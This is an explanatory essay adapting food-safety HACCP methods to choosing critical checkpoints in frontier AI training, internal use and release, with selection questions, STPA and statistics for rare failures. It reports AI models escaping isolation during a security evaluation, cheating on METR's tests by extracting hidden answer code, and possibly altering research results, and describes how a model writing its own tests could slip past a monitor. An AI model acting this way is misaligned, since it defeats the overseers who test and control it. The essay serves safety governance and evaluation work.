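# Critical checkpoints and corrective actions in frontier AI development and release

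## What a critical checkpoint is and where it can sit in a model's development

A critical checkpoint in AI development is a step at which a developer may not continue unless the model, or the safeguards around it, meet stated criteria. A step is *critical* when no later step would reliably prevent the harm. In frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, these steps range from the first training run to changes the developer makes after release. Food manufacturers have used a very similar idea for half a century, and its parts are easier to see in the production of a beef patty than in the development of a language model.

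Raw ground beef can carry *Salmonella* and dangerous strains of *E. coli*. A factory that sells frozen cooked patties kills these bacteria by cooking the patties, and if the oven fails, freezing and packing won't kill them. *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), from the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF), which advises the US government, uses this as a worked example. The plant's safety team concludes that every patty needs heat equivalent to 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds. Staff can check this directly, by measuring the temperature inside the patties as they leave the oven, or indirectly, by keeping the oven temperature, humidity, belt speed and patty thickness within set values. Either way, the written plan specifies in advance what staff do with a batch that falls short, so they don't have to decide when it is due to ship.

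### From astronaut food to seven principles

The method is called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). It began in NASA's space programme, where food poisoning could have killed an astronaut in a space suit. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* mainly credits Paul Lachance, who ran the food work at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, and Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at the food company Pillsbury. Early in the Gemini flights, Lachance's team mostly tested finished food and destroyed batch after batch when they found irregularities. From 1963, the Apollo programme told all its contractors to look for possible points of failure in every critical system. Its engineers were thinking of spacecraft hardware, but food counted as critical too. Lachance and Bauman therefore asked where in the process a hazard could enter and how to prevent or remove it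 there, and they took frequent measurements at those points. The Institute of Food Technologists' *HACCP is dead* recounts that they did not send up any food for which they could find no adequate control.

Testing finished food had been so unsatisfactory partly because rare contamination takes many samples to detect. If 1 item in 100 is contaminated, the chance that 300 random samples all come back clean is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, so it takes about 300 clean samples to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. Food Safety Magazine's *Beyond HACCP* (2002) gives the same figure, and 60 clean samples for a 5% rate. Laboratory results also take days or longer, while a thermometer gives a reading when the batch is still beside the oven.

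Pillsbury presented the system publicly in 1971. Two people died of botulism from canned soup that summer, and in 1973 makers of low-acid canned food became the first companies regulated under HACCP. US rules for meat, poultry, seafood and juice came only after an *E. coli* outbreak in 1993. By then the original three principles had grown to seven. The list below roughly follows the international standard, Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969, last revised in 2022), and uses the patty plant as an example.

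1. Conduct a hazard analysis and identify control measures. Bacteria in the raw meat are the hazard, and cooking controls them.
2. Determine the critical control points. Here, the cooking step.
3. Establish validated critical limits: 155°F for 16 seconds, with evidence that this kills enough of the bacteria.
4. Establish a system to monitor the critical control points, which means a thermometer and a trained person who reads it.
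5. Establish corrective actions for a missed limit.
6. Validate the plan, then verify that it works as intended. Experts from outside the team might go over the whole system once a year.
7. Document all of this, including the readings.

In HACCP, NACMCF defines a control point as any step where a hazard can be controlled, and a critical control point as a step where control is essential to prevent the hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. Most of what keeps a plant's food safe doesn't meet the second definition. Staff wash their hands, clean the equipment and keep out pests, and Codex Alimentarius treats these practices as the foundation a HACCP plan needs. A worker shouldn't handle raw patties with dirty hands, but the patties are cooked afterwards. Cooking is critical because no later step kills the microbes that survive it.

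Food plants often misjudge which controls are critical, according to Food Safety Magazine. Some put a critical control point wherever a hazard arises, even when a later step could deal with several hazards at once, and end up with too many records to keep. Others treat nearly every control as routine practice and count only the metal detector as critical, because it monitors itself. Some companies also leave a hazard in place because they expect a later business to deal with it, but don't warn that business. A training team at an AI company could easily do the same by assuming that the release review will catch whatever the team let through.

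### Does the comparison carry over?

No AI developer seems to have published a HACCP plan for a frontier model, so the comparison here is original and untested. The closest published work is *Risk assessment at AGI companies* by Koessler and Schuett (2023), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They reviewed risk techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, selected ten for AI companies, and listed HACCP in an appendix of techniques they had excluded. They thought it might be too simplistic for catastrophic risks that arise from complex interactions between many events. They also noted that HACCP extends to treating risks, while their review was about assessing them.

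The fact that HACCP treats risks is not a problem for a company that wants to know when to stop. The worry about simplicity is more serious. A patty moves along a belt in one direction, and an oven's heat is far easier to measure than a model's behaviour. If a harm emerges from several models, their users and commercial pressure acting together, there may be no single step where anyone could have prevented it. HACCP's vocabulary seems to fit best when a harm can happen only after the developer takes a particular step, such as starting a training run or giving staff access to a model. Many of the harms people worry about from frontier AI are of this kind, though certainly not all.

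A more similar concept in AI research is the "quality gate", which *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) borrows from software engineering. The paper covers high-risk AI systems in general, and its gates mainly help a team plan and document design decisions over a system's life.

The cooking step corresponds to a critical checkpoint. The other terms carry across like this:

| Term | In AI development | In the patty plant |
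|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What the developer measures or shows at a critical checkpoint | Heat inside the patty |
| Limit | The value or finding that separates a pass from a fail | 155°F for 16 seconds |
| Alert level | A stricter value, short of the limit, that starts preparation | A reading still above 155°F but drifting down |
| Safeguard | A measure that prevents or limits harm, such as isolation, monitoring, refusal training or access rules | Cooking itself |
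| Corrective action | The response the developer fixes in advance for a missed limit, including what happens to anything the failure has already affected | Fix the cause, deal with the batch, record both |
| Hold | A stop on a run, use or release that lasts until the developer meets a stated restart condition | Keeping the batch back until someone has decided its fate |

### The path of a frontier model

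A HACCP team draws a flow diagram of its process early on, then checks it on site. General diagrams of the AI lifecycle also exist, including one from the OECD that the US standards agency NIST has adopted. These are meant to cover every kind of AI, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) cautions that they may differ from how companies develop particular frontier models. Five stages are enough for a working diagram of a frontier model's development.

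Pretraining comes first. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer adjusts the weights for weeks or months, on thousands of chips, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing and code. The resulting model encodes a great deal of information but does not yet follow instructions reliably. Some of that information may be useful for weapons or hacking, and nobody has measured this yet. Someone may also steal the weights, and a thief can ignore any rules the developer later sets for their use.

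During training, engineers store a copy of the model's weights at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash and can test or return to an earlier version. They call each copy a "checkpoint", but saving one does not stop training. Here a stored copy is a *saved snapshot*, and "checkpoint" on its own always means a critical checkpoint. A critical checkpoint can involve a saved snapshot, for example when a developer decides that a run may not continue until a particular snapshot has passed its tests.

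Post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. Part of it involves showing the model good answers. Another part consists of reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. If the scoring has a loophole, the run can teach the model to exploit it. A tool-using model also takes real actions during these runs, on computers that the developer believes are sealed off. If they are not, the model could do damage outside them while it is still in training, before anyone has considered releasing it.

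Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help build its successor. It works close to the company's most sensitive property, and there are no outside customers to notice odd behaviour. An unauthorised action at this stage could leak secrets or leave a flaw in the tools that later safety tests rely on.

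External release gives people outside the company access to the model. The model usually stays on the company's servers, so the company can monitor it for misuse and withdraw it if necessary. A company that publishes the weights gives up that control, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Release also multiplies the number of tasks the model performs, so a failure too rare to show up in testing may happen every day. Some of the new users will try to get around the safeguards.

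After release, the company keeps changing the product by connecting the model to new tools, letting it work alone for longer, loosening a filter that annoyed customers, or training the model a little more. Any of these changes can invalidate an approval based on the earlier setup. Food producers face the same problem when they change a recipe. Under the Codex Alimentarius, they should review the HACCP system whenever a new ingredient, process or piece of equipment could affect the hazards.

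Development doesn't always follow this sequence. Staff may start using a snapshot from the middle of an RL run, and a released model may become the starting point for another run. A critical checkpoint can therefore sit between two stages or partway through one. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to assess risks before smaller training runs, before the final large one, before fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and even before testing the model, presumably because a test of dangerous abilities can itself do harm. They cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% agreed that they should do so before training.

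An assessment becomes part of a critical checkpoint once the company has stated which result would prevent the next step. An assessment alone does not prevent that step, and Koessler and Schuett warn that carrying one out may be easier and cheaper than acting on its results.

### Capability thresholds, safety cases and release gates

People often confuse three other common terms with "checkpoint" or with each other.

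A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to that month's edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI can still release the model once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry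 body, similarly describes thresholds as an aid to deciding when a model needs more assessment or safeguards and when the developer should pause.

A *safety case* is a developer's reasoned explanation, backed by test results and other evidence, of why people can safely use a system for one particular purpose in one particular setting. So a sound case for a chatbot that answers questions from the public does not cover the same model working overnight with permission to change the company's code.

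A *release gate*, the decision point just before outsiders get access, is probably the most familiar place to put a critical checkpoint, but it comes after the RL runs and often after months of internal use. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, so most companies had accepted in writing that release is not the only point where they might have to stop.

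Suppose a model in training does well enough on hacking tests to cross a capability threshold, and the company's framework therefore requires stronger safeguards. Engineers build them, then write a safety case for giving the model to a few vetted security firms. At the release gate, someone reads the case and decides whether to approve the release. If the model could already have attacked outside computers from its training environment, that decision comes too late, and the company needed a critical checkpoint before the training run began.

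The running example is an invented developer training a model that uses tools such as a web browser and a command line. The developer wants the model to take fewer than 1 unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks, a figure that is also invented.

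## Choosing which steps become critical checkpoints

If the hypothetical developer stopped work for a check at every step, it would get little done, and its staff would soon start approving work without checking it properly. It needs to pick a few steps, and it can do this in the same order as a HACCP team, by listing the hazards, mapping the steps, and then asking the same questions about each step.

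The hazards have to be concrete enough for the team to work out what conditions each one requires. "The model might misbehave" is too vague. A more useful entry would be that the model, partway through a task, finds a password in a log file and uses it to open a system it wasn't given access to. That hazard requires a working command line and a connection to a system worth opening. Other hazards require different conditions. For example, a thief can steal the weights of a model that has never used a tool. The team should therefore go through the questions separately for each hazard, since a step can be critical for one and irrelevant to another. The invented developer is concerned here only with unauthorised actions.

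The map should show what staff actually do, including shortcuts. If researchers try out half-trained snapshots on their own laptops, that belongs on the map even if it isn't in an official diagram. It also helps to record what the model can access at each step.

### Four questions for each step

1. Does the hazard arise here, or grow?
2. Can a control act here, and is it strong enough to bring the hazard down to an acceptable level?
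3. If that control failed, would a later step catch the failure before it did harm?
4. Can the developer hold the step partway through, or undo it afterwards?

A step becomes critical when the first two answers are yes and the third is no. The fourth answer determines where the checkpoint should go. Engineers can pause a training run and return to a saved snapshot, so a checkpoint can sit inside the run and use evidence from its first part. Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer has to decide whether to publish before the step begins. If no control is strong enough and no later step would help, the developer has to redesign the step, perhaps by disconnecting the model from the internet, or not take it.

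The Codex Alimentarius food hygiene text includes a decision tree for the same purpose. In the 2022 version, a food safety team first asks whether routine good practice, such as cleaning, can control the hazard at this step. If it can, the step is not a critical control point. Otherwise the team asks whether a specific control measure exists there, and then whether a later step will remove the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. If so, the later step is the critical control point. Finally, the team asks whether the current step can remove or sufficiently reduce the hazard. If it can't, the team has to change the process or the product.

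The two sets of questions overlap heavily, but the Codex tree doesn't include the words "before it did harm". A patty can't hurt anyone until someone eats it, so any later step in the factory can catch the problem in time, but a tool-using model can do damage during training, long before any release review. The Codex tree also has no question about undoing a step, presumably because a factory can usually hold back or destroy a bad batch. An AI developer can delete its own copy of a model, but that doesn't recover secrets the model has already sent elsewhere.

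### Nine candidate steps, four checkpoints

The invented developer's map has nine steps that might need a checkpoint. The answers below, also invented, are for unauthorised actions.

| Candidate step | Does the hazard arise or grow? | Can a control act? | Would a later step catch a failure before harm? | Can the developer hold or undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining data | Slightly | Partly | Yes | Both | Ordinary control |
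| Pretraining | Slightly | Partly | Yes | Both | Ordinary control |
| Writing RL tasks and scorers | Yes | Yes | Yes, the pilot | Both | Ordinary control |
| Pilot RL run with simulated tools | Yes | Yes | Yes, the check before scale-up | Both | Ordinary control |
| Scaling up the RL run with real tools | Yes, sharply | Yes | No | Hold the run, but not undo outside effects | **Critical checkpoint** |
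| Testing the trained model in the same sealed environment | No | Yes | Not for an escape | Hold the tests | Ordinary control |
| First internal use with tools | Yes | Yes | No | Hold access, but not undo leaks | **Critical checkpoint** |
| External release | Yes | Yes | No | Withdraw access, but not undo harm | **Critical checkpoint** |
| Later widening of access | Yes | Yes | No | Usually reverse the change, but not undo harm | **Critical checkpoint** |

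The model has no tools during pretraining, so it can't act on real systems at that stage, though filtering the data may keep out some knowledge that would make unauthorised actions easier later. The scorers are more worrying because they may contain loopholes, and engineers should review each one carefully. They can then see its effect on the model in a small pilot run. The browser and command line in the pilot are simulated and return made-up results, so an unauthorised action there harms no one.

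Scaling up the run changes that, because the model gets real tools and uses them far more often. If the full run contains 2 million tasks (an invented figure), a model that only just met the developer's target could still take almost 2,000 unauthorised actions. OpenAI has given similar reasons for controlling its research models more tightly. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company said these models haven't finished their safety training and carry out huge numbers of operations in training without a person checking each one. Research can also involve much bigger set-ups than the public gets. OpenAI's example was 10,000 agents, or copies of a model acting with tools, that worked on a single mathematical problem.

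Of the decisions in the table, leaving testing off the list is the hardest to defend. OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, so testing can be dangerous. The hypothetical developer can leave testing off because it tests the model inside the environment it has already approved for the full RL run, with the same permissions. A hacking test that needed a new network connection would add to the hazard, so the developer would have to treat that test as a first use with tools.

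A model's first internal use can look safer than it is because nobody outside the company has access yet, but the model has already left the sealed environment. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared an accident at this stage to a plane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. The same article describes a slower danger. Companies increasingly use models to write the code that researchers use to run experiments, and a model could alter results or hide inconvenient ones. The developer might then use the faulty results in its release review, which would make that review a poor safeguard against this kind of failure.

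External release is an easier case. The developer can usually withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but by then a customer may have lost data.

Wider access is the hardest of the four to define. If every small update counts, the developer would have to hold a safety review each week, but if only a new model counts, someone could turn a cautious assistant into an unsupervised one through a series of settings changes. One workable rule is that a change needs a new decision when it lets the model reach a system, work unsupervised for a length of time, or serve a group of users that the last approval didn't cover. Under this rule, a faster version of an approved browser tool would not need a new decision, but a first connection to customers' email accounts would.

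### Where OpenAI and Anthropic have put their own

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reported that before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review of both the model and the safeguards around it. This review is very close to a critical checkpoint, because OpenAI also says that it will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

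OpenAI relies on different protections at different stages. In research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) is reliable enough yet to prevent harm by itself. Internal deployment gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI considers a major change in risk. Before allowing this, staff test whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and whether a monitor could detect unsafe behaviour. They also replay records of real work with Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. External deployment requires a wider set of evaluations and, for the most capable models, tests by outside organisations.

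These two boundaries match the invented developer's second and third checkpoints. The first, scaling up an RL run, falls inside OpenAI's research stage, where OpenAI has also been adding requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August 2026 the company held back its largest planned RL run while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards from smaller-scale training and evaluations. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that by the time OpenAI introduced its central system for stopping research models, every research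 task in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety justification.

OpenAI's scheme does not treat later widening of access as a separate stage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place" after deployment, which is weaker than requiring an assessment before access widens. OpenAI restricts some of its models' strongest abilities to vetted users through the programmes Daybreak, for cyber defenders, and Rosalind, for life scientists. Admitting each further group would be a natural point for a new decision.

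OpenAI uses several imperfect layers of protection, so that if isolation fails, monitoring should catch the problem. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the third selection question harder to answer, because every team can say that another layer would catch its mistakes, and then no step looks critical. Under a note to the Codex tree for a similar case in food, two steps should both count as critical if their control measures work in combination against the same hazard. The invented developer could apply this to isolation during training and permission limits during internal use. It should answer yes to the third question only if it has evidence that the later layer works when the earlier one has failed.

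Anthropic has put two stops in other places, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei says that even this short wait prevents the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model immediately starts work on the next (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). It also gives human researchers time to study the model first.

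The 14-day rule applies to one kind of internal use, so a developer following the selection procedure would find it under "first internal use with tools". But the rule sets a waiting period and no criterion. On day 15 the research may begin whatever people have learned about the model, unless another rule prevents it. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the start, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, reasonably complains that Anthropic itself draws the line between that work and capabilities research. The wait gives a checkpoint time to work, but someone still has to decide what the researchers are looking for and which findings would extend the wait.

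Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reasons were to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January.

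Pretraining is an ordinary control in the invented developer's table, but it is critical here because the hazard is theft of weights. Pretraining creates the weights, and no later step can retrieve a stolen copy. The four questions therefore make the start of pretraining critical, and Anthropic was right to put a stop there. Whether the stop was a critical checkpoint in the full sense depends on how precisely Anthropic had defined "satisfied" beforehand. Outsiders can't easily tell, since, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The same post gives one reason to believe in the delay, which is that Anthropic had already disclosed it in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

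Published rules for internal deployment have more gaps than either announcement might suggest. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a generic AI company using public material, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They found a named role with authority to expand a model's deployment temporarily before an audit, but no matching role with authority to reduce it. They caution that companies may have such a role without disclosing it. Even so, a checkpoint needs rules for both expanding and reducing a model's deployment within the company, and the published rules they found cover only expansion.

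### Hazards that no single step creates

The main objection to this approach is that HACCP assumes a linear process in which each hazard enters or leaves at an identifiable point. Inside an AI company, a model writes code, staff review it, automated tests check it and a monitor looks for anything suspicious. These activities happen at the same time and affect one another. Carlucci and colleagues argue that serious hazards can come from these interactions even when no part has failed.

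Suppose the invented developer's engineers approve the model's code quickly because the automated tests pass, but the model wrote many of those tests. The monitor skips test files because someone turned off that check after too many false alarms. Each arrangement made sense to the person who chose it, but together they leave nobody checking whether the model has given itself more permissions. A step-by-step review of the map could easily miss this.

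Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards of this kind. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, proposed the underlying theory of accidents in the early 2000s and later developed the method with John Thomas. STPA treats safety as a matter of control, so analysts ask who or what is supposed to keep a process within bounds and how that could go wrong. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA's four steps and illustrates the first with a roof repair.

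1. Define the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system. A roofing firm wants to avoid deaths, and the hazard is a worker falling from a steep edge. The firm can put up a fence on this roof but not on the neighbour's, so the neighbour's roof lies outside the boundary.
2. Draw the control loops. These show each controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, along with the actions it can take and the feedback it receives.
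3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each action, the team asks in what circumstances it would be dangerous to take it, not to take it, or to take it at the wrong time.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The controller may lack feedback, have a mistaken picture of what is happening, or follow a bad rule. The team turns the answers into safety requirements.

For the invented developer, the reviewer is a controller and approving a code change is a control action. Approval is unsafe if the change expands the model's permissions and the reviewer wrongly believes the monitor has examined it. In the fourth step, the team would ask why the reviewer believes this and find that nobody receives a list of what the monitor skips. This leads to the requirement that reviewers be able to see which changes have had no independent check.

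That requirement can then become part of a checkpoint. Before first using the model internally with tools, the developer would have to show that the model can't alter the tests its own approval depends on, and that reviewers can see what the monitor has skipped. The analysis might also add an entry to the map, because letting the model write its own tests widens its access, even though the engineer who allowed it probably saw it as a convenience.

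A company that uses STPA still needs a short list of critical checkpoints, because it can't stop its research over every finding. Carlucci and colleagues began with a related method for finding gaps in a system's written description, and that method alone turned up about 50 points where the public record was incomplete or inconsistent. They also accept that different analysts would draw different control loops and find different hazards. A safety engineer might object that if the danger lies in the interactions, a handful of checkpoints gives false comfort and the company should work from the full analysis. But the company would still have to decide which findings should block the next step. The company can use the four questions to decide this, and STPA improves the list of hazards it applies them to.

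There is still little evidence that STPA works well for frontier AI. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data from a real company and describe their results as exploratory. Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three systems more modest than frontier AI: a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an RL system that sets insulin doses, and tools that turn text into images. They found that its main steps carried over, but that analysts had to adapt them to systems with opaque workings and complex outputs. Neither study tried to measure whether companies that use STPA have fewer accidents. Still, trying STPA before choosing checkpoints seems to have little downside for a developer beyond some staff time.

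Neither the questions nor a better list of steps can handle every hazard. One hazard in the study by Carlucci and colleagues is that safeguards no longer match what the model can do or how independently it works. The corresponding requirement is that they match *at all times*. A developer can confirm the match on the day of a checkpoint, but over the following months reviewers may get used to the model and read less of its code, and engineers may add exceptions to the monitor. None of these changes is a new step, so none of the four checkpoints applies, and the developer has to look for such changes while the model is in use.

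## Why model behaviour is hard to measure as a quantity

How often a model deceives people depends on the situations it is put in, so it has no single "rate of deception" to measure. One test might find deception in 2% of conversations and another in 9% (both figures are invented), and both tests could be working perfectly because they put the model in different situations. A beef patty, by contrast, has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it. If two thermometers in the same spot disagree, at least one is wrong, and staff can find out which by putting both in boiling water.

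The invented developer's target of fewer than 1 unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks has the same problem. Written out in full, the failure rate is

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\Pr\big(G(o)=1 \mid x, T, S\big)$$

Here $x$ is a task from a collection $D$, $T$ is the set of tools the model can use, and $S$ covers settings such as how long the model reasons and how much randomness goes into its choice of words. The record of what the model does is $o$. The grader $G$ marks it 1 if it contains an unauthorised action and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over tasks. Changing the tasks, tools, settings or grader can change $r$ even when the weights stay the same. A figure of 0.1% therefore means very little unless the developer reports all four.

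A change in settings alone can greatly alter how often a model gives harmful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. The same weights then gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions when the model could reason before answering, and to 42% when reasoning was switched off. Each rate is correct for its own setting, and neither is the model's one true rate. A company that switches reasoning off to save money will get something like the higher rate, even if its safety team only ever saw the lower one.

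A model's score also depends on how randomly its answers are sampled. Evaluators sometimes reduce this randomness to get steadier scores, but Miller (2024) advises against it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In his example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to 100% across the questions. Its average score is 67%. Without randomness, the model always gives its more likely answer and its score rises to 75%, even though the model has not changed.

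Developers can track pretraining with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a fixed body of text, but they have no similar shared scale for unauthorised actions.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists met this problem long ago with personality tests, because nobody can observe a person's extraversion directly. They call what they are trying to measure a construct. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct the test is named after.

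Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI should borrow the methods social scientists use for contested ideas such as democracy or ideology. They adapt a framework with four levels, which would look like this for the invented developer:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by "unauthorised action", from deleting a database to reading a colleague's calendar.
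2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. The developer might count any action that opens, changes or sends something the task's written permissions don't cover.
3. The measurement instruments are the test tasks, the simulated office they take place in, the program that reads the logs, the instructions for human reviewers and the rule for adding everything up.
4. The measurements are the numbers that come out.

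Many disagreements about a score are about the second level. If a model finds a password, opens one system with it and reads 40 files, evaluators could count 1 unauthorised action or 41. They could also disagree about whether a failed attempt to log in counts. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to settle the definition separately from the code, partly so that people who can't read the code can join the argument. In the calculations below, a task counts as one failure if it contains any unauthorised action.

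A test can measure a behaviour poorly even when the behaviour is well defined. If all the tasks involve passwords, a clean result is weak evidence of what the model does with email. Wallach and colleagues also insist that evaluators recheck validity whenever they use a test in a new context. Evaluators would therefore need to recheck a test that works for a coding assistant before applying it to the same model with access to a payroll system.

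Existing tests often lack agreed definitions and statistical checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers single out alignment benchmarks as often having this problem, and give "harmlessness" as an example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These were mostly academic benchmarks published up to 2024. Developers' private safety tests may be better, but outsiders usually can't check.

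In June 2026, METR's estimate of the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated on many of them, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

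| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Each rule for scoring cheating measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure indicates roughly how long a task the model will complete honestly, while counting it as success indicates roughly what the model can get a grader to accept. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If a developer had set a hypothetical limit of 40 hours, the model would have been under it by METR's usual rule and over it by either of the others.

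METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. This judgement seems reasonable, but it doesn't rest on the test METR set out to run. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced different figures.

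### What 3,000 clean tasks can show

Now suppose the developer has settled its definition, has a perfect grader, and draws its test tasks at random from the work the model will really do. It runs 3,000 separate tasks (all the test figures from here on are invented) and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, and for small rates the answer is close to

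$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With $n = 3{,}000$, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. This is the same arithmetic that requires about 300 clean food samples to rule out a contamination rate of 1%. So the developer has only just met its target, and with the best result it could possibly have had.

Even a couple of failures make it much harder to show that the true rate is below the limit. Two failures in 3,000 trials give an observed rate of 0.067%, below the limit of 0.1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.21%.

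| Failures in 3,000 tasks | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Tasks needed to show a rate below 0.1% with this many failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.16% | About 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.067% | 0.21% | About 6,300 |

An observed rate below the limit is therefore weak evidence that the model meets the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce two or fewer failures about 42% of the time. The last column also assumes that the developer picks the number of tasks beforehand, because a developer that keeps retesting will eventually get a clean run.

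The usual formula for error bars doesn't work here. Miller recommends it for ordinary benchmarks with many questions, where it works well. For a pass-or-fail test with average score $\bar{s}$, the standard error is $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, which is zero when there are no failures. Taken literally, this result would mean the developer could be certain that its model never misbehaves. The formula needs enough questions for both passes and failures to occur regularly, and 3,000 is too few for a failure this rare.

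Real tests are also rarely 3,000 separate tasks. Writing a realistic task for a tool-using model takes work, so the developer might write 300 and run each one 10 times. A model that leaves a password alone on the first attempt will probably leave it alone on the second, so the repeats add less information than new tasks would. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the effective sample is

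$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3000}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.2} \approx 1070$$

A run with no failures now gives an upper bound of roughly 0.28%, nearly three times the limit. However many times the developer repeats the 300 tasks, this correlation keeps the effective sample from exceeding 1,500, so the developer has to write more tasks to bring the bound under the limit. The developer also can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because every result is the same, and would have to take the figure from an earlier model that did fail.

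One reading test that Miller analysed has 9,622 questions, but they concern only 588 passages of text. When he accounted for the shared passages, the standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times larger, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The same problem could easily go unnoticed in tests of tool use, for example when 300 tasks all take place in one simulated company with the same file system.

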